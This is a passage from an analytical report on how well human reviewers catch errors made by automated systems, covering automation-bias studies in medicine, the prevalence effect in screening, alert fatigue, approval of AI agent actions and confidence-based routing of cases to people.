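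Interruptions made no measurable difference to how often students went along with wrong alerts. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.3% of interrupted scenarios and 79.2% of comparable uninterrupted ones. Complexity made no measurable difference to this either. In scenarios with eight medicines and a longer patient history, students missed 75.0% of the dangerous medicines that the software failed to flag, and the small drop from 79.2% could easily be chance. Complexity made a difference only when there were no alerts, where students withheld a safe medicine in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones.

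These null results are weak evidence that interruptions and complexity are harmless on a hospital ward. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, which helped interrupted students resume them. The complex scenarios may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both kinds of scenario.

Of the 1,049 errors students made in the experiment, 314 had nothing to do with the planted dangers or the alerts. Most of these were slips in copying out the prescription. A review step that makes people re-enter information gives them extra chances to make mistakes.

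### How often the alerts have to be right

A hospital could use these rates to ask how good its alerts must be before they beat having none. Let p be the share of scenarios in which the alerts are correct. Counting only missed dangers, alerts help if

8.3p + 77.8(1 − p) < 49.1

This gives p > 28.7 / 69.5, or about 41%, so alerts could be wrong more often than right and still reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions.

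The same calculation for wrongly withheld medicines is much less forgiving:

5.3p + 64.3(1 − p) < 7.4

Alerts reduce the number of safe medicines wrongly withheld only if p, the share of scenarios in which the alerts are correct, exceeds 56.9 / 59.0, or about 96%. Students rarely withheld a safe medicine without an alert, so correct alerts could prevent very few of these errors, while false alerts caused a great many. For alerts to reduce the total of both kinds of error, 13.6p + 142.1(1 − p) must be less than 56.5, so p must exceed about 67%.

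The combined break-even figure depends heavily on how a hospital weighs the two errors and how often a list of medicines contains a dangerous one. If a missed danger does five times as much harm as a withheld medicine, the figure falls to about 49%. If the two errors are weighted equally but only one list in ten contains a dangerous medicine, it rises to about 91%.

None of these numbers is a target for a real hospital. The participants were students with little experience of prescribing. Every scenario with wrong alerts combined a missing alert with a false one, although real software often makes one mistake without the other. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the alerts are. Doctors would probably ignore a system that was wrong in a third of cases. They may check less when a system is nearly always right, and Lyell and colleagues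 cite research in which highly accurate automation made automation bias worse.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of doctors using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

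Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three doctors then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

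| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These differences understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six cases, and only three included one. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the whole raw gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the cases with wrong recommendations. The doctors given those recommendations would then have got about 62% of those cases right, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

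The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors who received the flawed advice would have done better on their own. Part of the gap may be due to the loss of good advice. In the prescribing experiment, which had a baseline, the miss rate was 69.5 percentage points higher with wrong alerts than with correct ones. Losing the helpful alert accounted for 40.8 of those points, and the harm from the wrong alert accounted for 28.7.

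Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of misinformation in general. The same errors in a colleague's note or a textbook might mislead a doctor just as easily, and no group in the trial received them that way. This is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias, but it matters less to a hospital deciding whether a doctor's review makes ChatGPT safe to use, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis whichever explanation is right.

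This matters when choosing a remedy, because if people are vulnerable to any plausible wrong text, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI may not help much. Doctors in the trial were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because every participant had taken it.

### Doctors who could see the outcomes

Reviewers who learn how their decisions turned out ought to find it easier to spot a faulty machine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026). Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

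The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. At those rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the "low sensitivity" patients would recover, so about five of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would not recover because of the false label.

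Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. On average, they overrated it (69.5) for the "highly sensitive" patients, whom the AI had favoured, but were about right (51.0) for the rest, whom they had treated less.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

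Following the label made it harder for doctors to discover that it was wrong. To judge whether a drug works, a doctor has to see what happens to similar patients who don't get it, and in the first experiment the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average doctor left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Most of them would have recovered, yet doctors still believed the drug helped.

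In the first experiment, neither doctors' general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how much its labels affected their treatment decisions. Asking who is sceptical of AI may therefore not help an organisation find good reviewers.

The experiments were very artificial. The doctors had no patient histories or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. The disease was invented, so they had no medical knowledge of it and it was reasonable to start by trusting the label. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. But the doctors' ratings of the drug should have moved further towards the recovery rates they had just seen. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public had produced the same pattern.

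### Heart tracings and mammograms

Researchers documented the problem in medical software long before ChatGPT. In *Automation bias* (2011), a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt noted that decision support usually improved overall performance. But in pooled results from four healthcare studies, incorrect support raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no support.

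Much of the older evidence concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Most modern ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis, which a doctor then confirms or corrects. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises a randomized trial in which Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave hospital residents ECGs with and without the computer's diagnosis. Showing the diagnosis raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68% when the computer was right, and lowered it from 57% to 48% when the computer was wrong.

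On these figures, the computer has to be right on only about 38% of ECGs for its diagnosis to help the residents, since each right diagnosis adds 15 points and each wrong one takes away 9. The harm from wrong diagnoses is much smaller here than in the prescribing experiment. Some other ECG results are worse. In a study by Hillson and colleagues (1995) that used simulated cases, the computer's diagnosis made primary care doctors more accurate overall and a quarter faster. But it was wrong about the heart rhythm on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of the doctors corrected one error and 10% the other.

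*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also found that accuracy rose when a single suggested diagnosis was correct and fell substantially when it was wrong. The participants, 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, read 100 ECGs. Their confidence in an answer was a poor predictor of whether it was right, so reviewers asked to mark the cases they feel unsure about would probably miss many errors.

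A wrong suggestion can also affect a decision without changing how the reviewer reads the evidence. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents a single ECG and included an erroneous computer interpretation for some of them. The error did not affect how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw the error recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

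Lindow and colleagues studied ordinary practice in the primary care centres of one Swedish region. For a six-month period, they collected every ECG on which the computer reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders. Experts re-read the first such ECG for each of the 988 patients and found that the computer was wrong on 89 (9%).

The patients' own doctors recorded an interpretation for 77 of these errors. They corrected 41 (53%) and accepted 36. Twelve patients started blood-thinning drugs they did not need. None had a major bleed, and five later got the correct diagnosis at a follow-up or from the region's anticoagulation service.

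The researchers looked up the doctors' decisions only where the computer had been wrong, so they could not measure the wrongful change rate. With a machine error rate of 9% and a catch rate of 53%, the break-even formula gives a limit of about 5%. If the Swedish doctors rejected more than one in 20 of the computer's correct diagnoses, their review would have increased the number of wrong diagnoses in this group. Two earlier hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite found higher catch rates, 76% and 85%, for the same kind of error.

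Reviewers have also accepted wrong advice in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues report in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* that experienced readers in a study by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) failed to overrule 33% to 48% of the software's incorrect advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found far lower catch rates when 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects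 on clinical reasoning, calls these results the clearest experimental estimate.

These catch rates may be lower than a hospital would see, because the researchers deliberately began with a run of correct suggestions. But a new product that performs well in its first weeks would have a similar effect. The radiologists also had to choose the exact category, so some of the errors may have been too small to change a patient's treatment.

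### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also do harm by trusting the machine too little. In the prescribing experiment, students overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, although each warned against a medicine the patient should not have received. They often justified this by naming the condition the medicine was meant to treat, such as vomiting, or by noting that the patient took it regularly. These reasons explain why someone wanted to prescribe the medicine but don't show that it was safe.

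Students who overrode false alerts usually gave a better reason, commonly that the drug reference listed no such problem. An organisation that collects reasons for overrides could check whether each reason addresses the warning at all, which takes much less work than finding the right answer for every case.

Doctors reading images and tracings departed from correct advice much more often than the students did. The residents in Tsai's study got 32% of ECGs wrong when shown the correct diagnosis. The radiologists in Dratsch's study gave a different rating from a correct suggestion about 18% to 20% of the time. Some of these doctors may have overlooked the suggestion or adopted only part of it rather than deliberately rejecting it, but their answers were still wrong.

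Rearranging the earlier break-even formula shows that a reviewer with catch rate s and wrongful change rate f reduces total errors only if the machine error rate is above f / (f + s).

| Reviewers and task | Catch rate | Wrongful change rate | Review reduces total errors if the machine error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues: students, medicine flagged | 35.7% | 8.3% | 19% |
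| Lyell and colleagues: students, medicine not flagged | 22.2% | 5.3% | 19% |
| Tsai: residents reading ECGs | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Dratsch: very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

The last column compares the reviewer with the machine working alone, unlike the earlier calculations, which were about whether a machine helps the person. If a mammogram system made 30 errors in every 100 cases, the very experienced radiologists would reduce them to about 29, and the inexperienced ones would raise them to about 38.

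The column weights both kinds of error equally. In a real alert system, far fewer than 19% of unflagged medicines are dangerous. But if missing a dangerous medicine does ten times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the threshold in the second row drops from 19% to about 2%.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar gap in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people were better than the AI, combining them tended to improve the result, and when the AI was better, adding the person tended to reduce accuracy. (Vinas and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, but its average result was the opposite.)

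This average includes many tasks and interfaces, so it can't predict how a particular review step will perform. But it suggests that an organisation should find out where its reviewers have knowledge the machine lacks before asking them to check everything. For example, a claims handler who can phone the garage has a way to be more accurate than the software that reads invoices, but she may not have one if she can only read the same blurred scan.

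Jussupow and colleagues describe some reasons why people reject good advice. People who consider themselves experts tend to be overconfident in their own judgement, and many people reject a system's advice too readily once they know the system is imperfect. In Dratsch's results, however, the most experienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions slightly less often than the others. They were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more willing to disagree.

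### Why some reviewers do much better

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a computer's recommendation when the risk score behind it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers used the scores to help decide whether to investigate reports that a child might be at risk, and a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the workers saw with the ones the system should have produced.

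This result is encouraging because it comes from real work rather than a test. The workers may not have caught every faulty score, and the study could not check each decision against a known right answer because even a correct score is only an estimate of risk. Still, the workers responded to the quality of the advice in a way that many participants in the experiments did not.

One likely reason is that they had other evidence. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look at the family's records, so a low score could conflict with something they had already heard. Students in the prescribing experiment also had independent evidence in the drug reference, but they had to decide to consult it and then find the right entry. Vinas's doctors could discover the truth only by tracking recoveries across dozens of patients. Evidence probably helps most when reviewers come across it in their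 normal work.

Expertise in the task itself also helps. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In the Swedish study, the primary care doctors asked a cardiologist about nine of the computer's errors, and the diagnosis was corrected every time. The experiments with an invented disease showed that general medical training helps less.

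Jussupow and colleagues explain why knowledge matters by comparing the machine's advice with the reviewer's first judgement. When the machine is wrong and the reviewer is right, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. If both have made the same mistake, nothing prompts her to reconsider, and the agreement makes her more confident. This will often happen to a reviewer who performs poorly without the machine, and reminding her to stay alert won't give her the knowledge she lacks.

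Some errors are also much easier to see than others. One of the Swedish ECGs seemed to show atrial flutter because the patient had moved their left leg. The part of the tracing that did not depend on that leg was clean, so a doctor who knew where to look could quickly reject the diagnosis. On other ECGs, the signs of a normal rhythm were small and visible in only some parts of the tracing. In the teaching-video study, larger planted errors were also easier to see.

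A missing alert may be harder to catch than a false one because nothing on the screen shows the reviewer what to check. Across the scenarios with wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine 13.5 percentage points more often than they withheld the safe one. The evidence is moderate because the difference was statistically clear only in the interrupted scenarios.

The proportion of wrong advice also varied widely between the studies. The alerts were wrong in half of the prescribing scenarios that had them, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 later mammograms, and the computer was wrong in 9% of the Swedish ECG diagnoses. People are more likely to miss rare errors, so experiments with frequent errors may overstate how often reviewers would catch the mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

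## Choosing which cases reach the reviewer

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how often errors turn up in her queue. The organisation has some control over this because it decides which cases she sees and how many.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tool appeared in 10% of the images and 30% when it appeared in 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

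Suppose a claims handler's misses followed the same pattern. Software that gets 10% of claims wrong makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, and she misses 16 of them. An upgrade that cuts the error rate to 1% leaves 10 errors, of which she misses 3. The software's errors have fallen tenfold, but the errors she misses have fallen only about fivefold. The upgrade is still worth having, but an insurer that assumed her old catch rate would underestimate how many errors get through.

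Most of the effect is a change in the threshold for objecting (see the section on measurement). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search for rare targets (present in 1% to 30% of trials) with a search for common ones (40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other objects, d', didn't reliably change.

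The true shift is probably less than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that studies with weak results were never published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so they miss some targets because they never looked at them.

Raising the threshold is often sensible. By the formula in the section on measurement, a reviewer with a d' of 2 minimizes total errors by setting her threshold at 0 when half of the outputs are wrong, and at about 2.3 when 1% are wrong. At that 1% rate, the best threshold is 0 again if an escaped error does 99 times as much harm as a spoiled output. Raising the threshold becomes a problem when reviewers adjust it for how rare errors are but not for how much harm they do.

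Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they come to expect nothing after a long run of "correct, nothing there". Without feedback, the shift sometimes disappears. In one face-matching experiment the paper cites, people missed more of the rare mismatches only if they received feedback.

In some experiments the effect reverses. When one category becomes rarer, people who sort items one at a time without feedback start to put more borderline items in it. Much of a claims handler's work is closer to sorting than to searching, and she seldom learns whether she was right, so rare errors could lead her to object to more borderline claims. The laboratory figures are therefore a better guide to scanning X-rays than to judging whether a repair bill is reasonable.

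### Mammograms and baggage

Specialists doing their real jobs seem to show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

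The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, where half of the cases had cancer. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% of healthy cases) than in the session (27%), although this difference could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, they give a threshold of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, which is the expected shift. But they also give a d' of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the session, so the radiologists may have searched less effectively in the clinic in addition to demanding more evidence.

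The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that knowing this should have lowered the radiologists' motivation, so it can't explain why they did better. But people may take extra care when they know they are being tested. The clinic's miss rate is based on only 50 cancers, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence of its size.

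Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in newly trained baggage screeners. The screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were rare in all but the fourth. They detected weapons better in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

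An average error rate can also hide the fact that some kinds of error are much rarer than others, and reviewers may be more likely to miss the rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and they may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. Still, if an insurer's software often misreads totals but almost never pays the wrong person, its handler could easily be good at checking totals but rarely notice a wrong payee.

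### Adding errors to the queue

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and his colleagues made people respond more slowly, had them search in pairs and added other, more common targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven manipulations raised detection of rare targets. It gave people feedback during short bursts of trials in which targets were common.

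*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people checked 1,000 X-rayed bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and gave feedback on those. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But their false alarms increased and d' stayed about the same, so the blocks had mainly lowered the threshold for reporting a target. Later experiments with cervical-cancer and airport screeners did find an increase in d' as well.

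Bursts take a lot of time. This experiment needed 400 extra bags for every 1,000, and the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases.

Spreading the extra targets through the ordinary work seems to help about as much. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. They then added 50 trials, either in one block or scattered among the rest. Both arrangements increased the share of rare targets the students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

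The added trials mostly helped students find targets that resembled the added ones. In another of their experiments, students looked for two different letters, one of which made up 80% of the added targets. When that letter was a rare target, students found it 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without the added trials. For the other letter, detection rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The added trials helped students find the more common letter even when they received no feedback, so a good part of the benefit came from seeing that letter more often.

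An organisation that already seeds errors to measure its reviewers may therefore also make them more vigilant, but mainly for the kinds of error it seeds. Seeding only misread totals probably won't help a handler notice a wrong payee. Airport threat image projection has the same limitation, since weapons vary far more than letters do.

Seeding enough errors to make them much more common can also add a lot of work. If 10 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the insurer has to add 100 claims with seeded errors to raise the proportion of wrong claims to 10%. Raising it to 50% takes 980, which nearly doubles the handler's work.

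Chen and Howe tested whether that time would be better spent on a second reader. They compared two people searching every image with one person searching each image plus many extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In both experiments, one with letters and one with blurred discs that imitated tumours, the single searcher's hits and false alarms both tended to rise with the extra images. The evidence that sensitivity (d') improved was weak, and Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

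### Flagging the suspicious cases

An organisation can take correct outputs out of the queue instead of adding wrong ones. It runs a detector over all the cases and shows the reviewer only those that look suspicious. Breast screening already has a stage like this. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that cancer is present on perhaps 0.5% of screening images but is much more common among the women whom the first reading refers for further tests.

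Suppose software processes 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the 9,900 correct cases. The reviewer then gets 90 alerts for real errors and 495 false alarms, so about 15% of the 585 alerts are real.

A detector that finds 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct cases sounds accurate, yet most of its alerts are false because correct cases outnumber errors by 99 to 1. If h is the share of errors the detector flags, a the share of correct cases it flags and q the machine error rate, the share of alerts that are real is

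qh / [qh + (1 − q)a]

Here is the same calculation for other error rates and for a more selective detector:

| Errors in 10,000 cases | Correct cases flagged | Alerts | Real errors among them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 925 | 450 | 49% |
| 100 | 5% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% |

When errors are rare, having the detector flag fewer correct cases helps the reviewer much more than having it find the last few errors. If 100 of 10,000 cases contained errors, and the detector found all 100 but also flagged 5% of the correct cases, only 17% of the flagged cases would contain errors.

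Reviewing only the alerts can leave far fewer errors than reviewing everything, even when 85% of the alerts are false. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the correct outputs. If she reviews all 10,000 cases, she misses 20 errors and spoils 495 correct outputs, so the organisation ends up with 515 errors instead of the 100 it started with. If she reviews only the alerts, 10 errors go unflagged, she misses 18 more and she spoils about 25 correct outputs, for a total of about 53 errors.

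Her break-even wrongful change rate rises from 0.8% when she reviews everything to about 14.5% when she reviews only the alerts. These figures probably overstate the detector's benefit a little. The correct cases it flags are the ones that look wrong, so she is likely to wrongly change a larger share of them than of ordinary correct cases.

The detector also limits how many errors review can correct. Even a perfect reviewer of these alerts would leave 10 errors uncorrected, and the more realistic reviewer corrects 72% of all errors (90% of 80%). If the detector and the original software share a weakness, the missed errors may all be of one kind.

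### Doctors who override drug alerts

A perfect reviewer would dismiss 495 of those 585 alerts, or 85%. We therefore can't tell from the share of alerts that doctors override whether the doctors are inattentive or the alerts are bad. Doctors override many drug alerts, and hospitals often blame alert fatigue, the idea that people who receive too many warnings stop paying attention.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate, meaning that the warning didn't apply to the patient or the doctor had a good clinical reason to go ahead. If the sample was typical, doctors inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts.

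The average covered very different kinds of alert. The researchers judged 92% of overridden allergy warnings appropriate, compared with 12% of overridden warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode both kinds at nearly the same rate, a little under 80%. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat them alike, but it probably needs to remove many of the allergy warnings and find out why doctors ignore the kidney warnings.

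*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looks for the causes of alert fatigue in three and a half years of records of the drug alerts and reminders about recommended care that 112 primary care clinicians received. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

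Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them.

These results favour removing repeats over cutting the number of patients, at least as a way to get more reminders accepted. They don't prove that repeats wear clinicians out. A clinician who rightly rejected a reminder in March has good reason to reject it again in June, and this lowers the acceptance rate even when the rejection is correct. Patients who trigger many reminders in one visit also tend to be sicker, and their clinicians may have more urgent problems to deal with. Still, a repeat with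 no new information takes up the clinician's time and is easy to remove.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who use AI agents face a similar stream of requests. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and describes a risk of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying much attention.

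Like any override rate, the 93% approval rate doesn't measure how well users review. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all requests, so a high approval rate isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. Users also refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because they want the agent to try another approach.

Another of the company's reports, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives reason not to read too much into approvals. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Neither the approval rates nor the interruption rates measure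 how many harmful actions users caught.

The developer can also ask for approval less often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Requiring approval only for outside changes would have produced two requests instead of 98, and both would have deserved careful review.

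### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and an organisation can set two thresholds on that score. For example, if the score is the probability that a claim is valid, the software pays claims above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out how to choose the thresholds.

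Without review, the software makes the more likely decision on each claim. If a claim has probability p of being valid, that decision is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer would therefore prevent one error for every two claims reviewed at a score of 50%, but only one for every 20 at 95%. If the organisation can review only a fixed number of claims, and both kinds of error are equally bad, it should review those with scores closest to 50%. As capacity grows, the additional reviews go to claims the software is less likely to get wrong, so each prevents fewer errors on average.

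An organisation that can vary its staffing can instead base the thresholds on costs. Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $100. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, review is worthwhile when the chance of a machine error is above 4%, so the thresholds are 4% and 96%. If wrongly paying a claim costs $1,000, the upper threshold rises to 99.6%, and many more claims go to a person.

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are perfect, but few are. If either kind of error costs $100 and the reviewer gets 6% of these claims wrong, each review costs $4 in time and an average of $6 in mistakes. Review is then worthwhile only when the machine's chance of error is above 10%, so the thresholds move to 10% and 90%. The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on uncertain cases, because blurred invoices that the software can't classify confidently are likely to be hard for her too.

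As a side benefit, this kind of routing gives the reviewer a queue with plenty of errors. This should weaken the prevalence effect, although none of the search experiments tested such a queue.

### When the machine is confident and wrong

Two thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 95% of the claims with a score of 95% are valid. Suppose the software pays 9,000 claims without review, and their average score is 99.5%. If the scores are calibrated, the insurer should expect about 45 of those payments to be wrong. If only 97% of the claims are valid, 270 payments are wrong.

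Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how unreliable such scores can be. She used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She tried eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. All eight matched human coders on 68% to 70% of questions. But she calculated that sending every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would mean reviewing anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration.

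In the configuration that flagged 0.9% of answers for review, at least 28% of all answers would have disagreed with the human coders and gone through unreviewed, so even a perfect reviewer could hardly have improved the result. This happened partly because the scores were not calibrated probabilities. In some configurations, the procedure could take the score from a point in the text before the model had given its final answer. An organisation that copies a threshold from another system may make the same kind of mistake without noticing.

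Sending a case to a person when several models disagree doesn't solve the problem either. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Yorke's main configuration matched the coders on 69.6% of all questions and on 79.0% of those where all eight configurations agreed, so about a fifth of the unanimous answers still differed from the coders' answers. The coders may have been wrong on some of those, but the models were versions of one system and probably shared many errors.

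The best protection is to also send reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases, to check whether the automated decisions are as accurate as their scores suggest. Errors will be rare in this sample, so the prevalence effect may return. Reviewers should therefore decide these cases without seeing the machine's answer, so that every case requires a judgment from them and they aren't just watching for a rare mistake.

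### Planning around an assumed correction rate

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares two ways to choose which food-assistance cases staff should check before payment. A risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, or a language model can flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Under the paper's main assumptions, using the risk model alone would cost about seven times as much as combining it with the language model's flags.

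Much of this difference comes from the simulation's assumptions about reviewers. A reviewer who looks at a flag takes 5 minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error, a rate that is assumed rather than measured. A reviewer who checks part of a case without a flag, such as all the earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

The simulation also assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour and corrects 80% of the real errors then fixes about 7.7 an hour. If she corrected only half of the real errors, she would still fix 4.8. If she corrected 80% but only 15% of the flags were real, as in the alert example, she would fix about 1.5. Checking six parts of cases an hour without flags fixes 0.6 errors if one part in five contains an error. Flags therefore help reviewers fix more errors even under quite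 pessimistic assumptions, but a state that used the 7.7 figure to decide how many reviewers to hire could end up with far too few.

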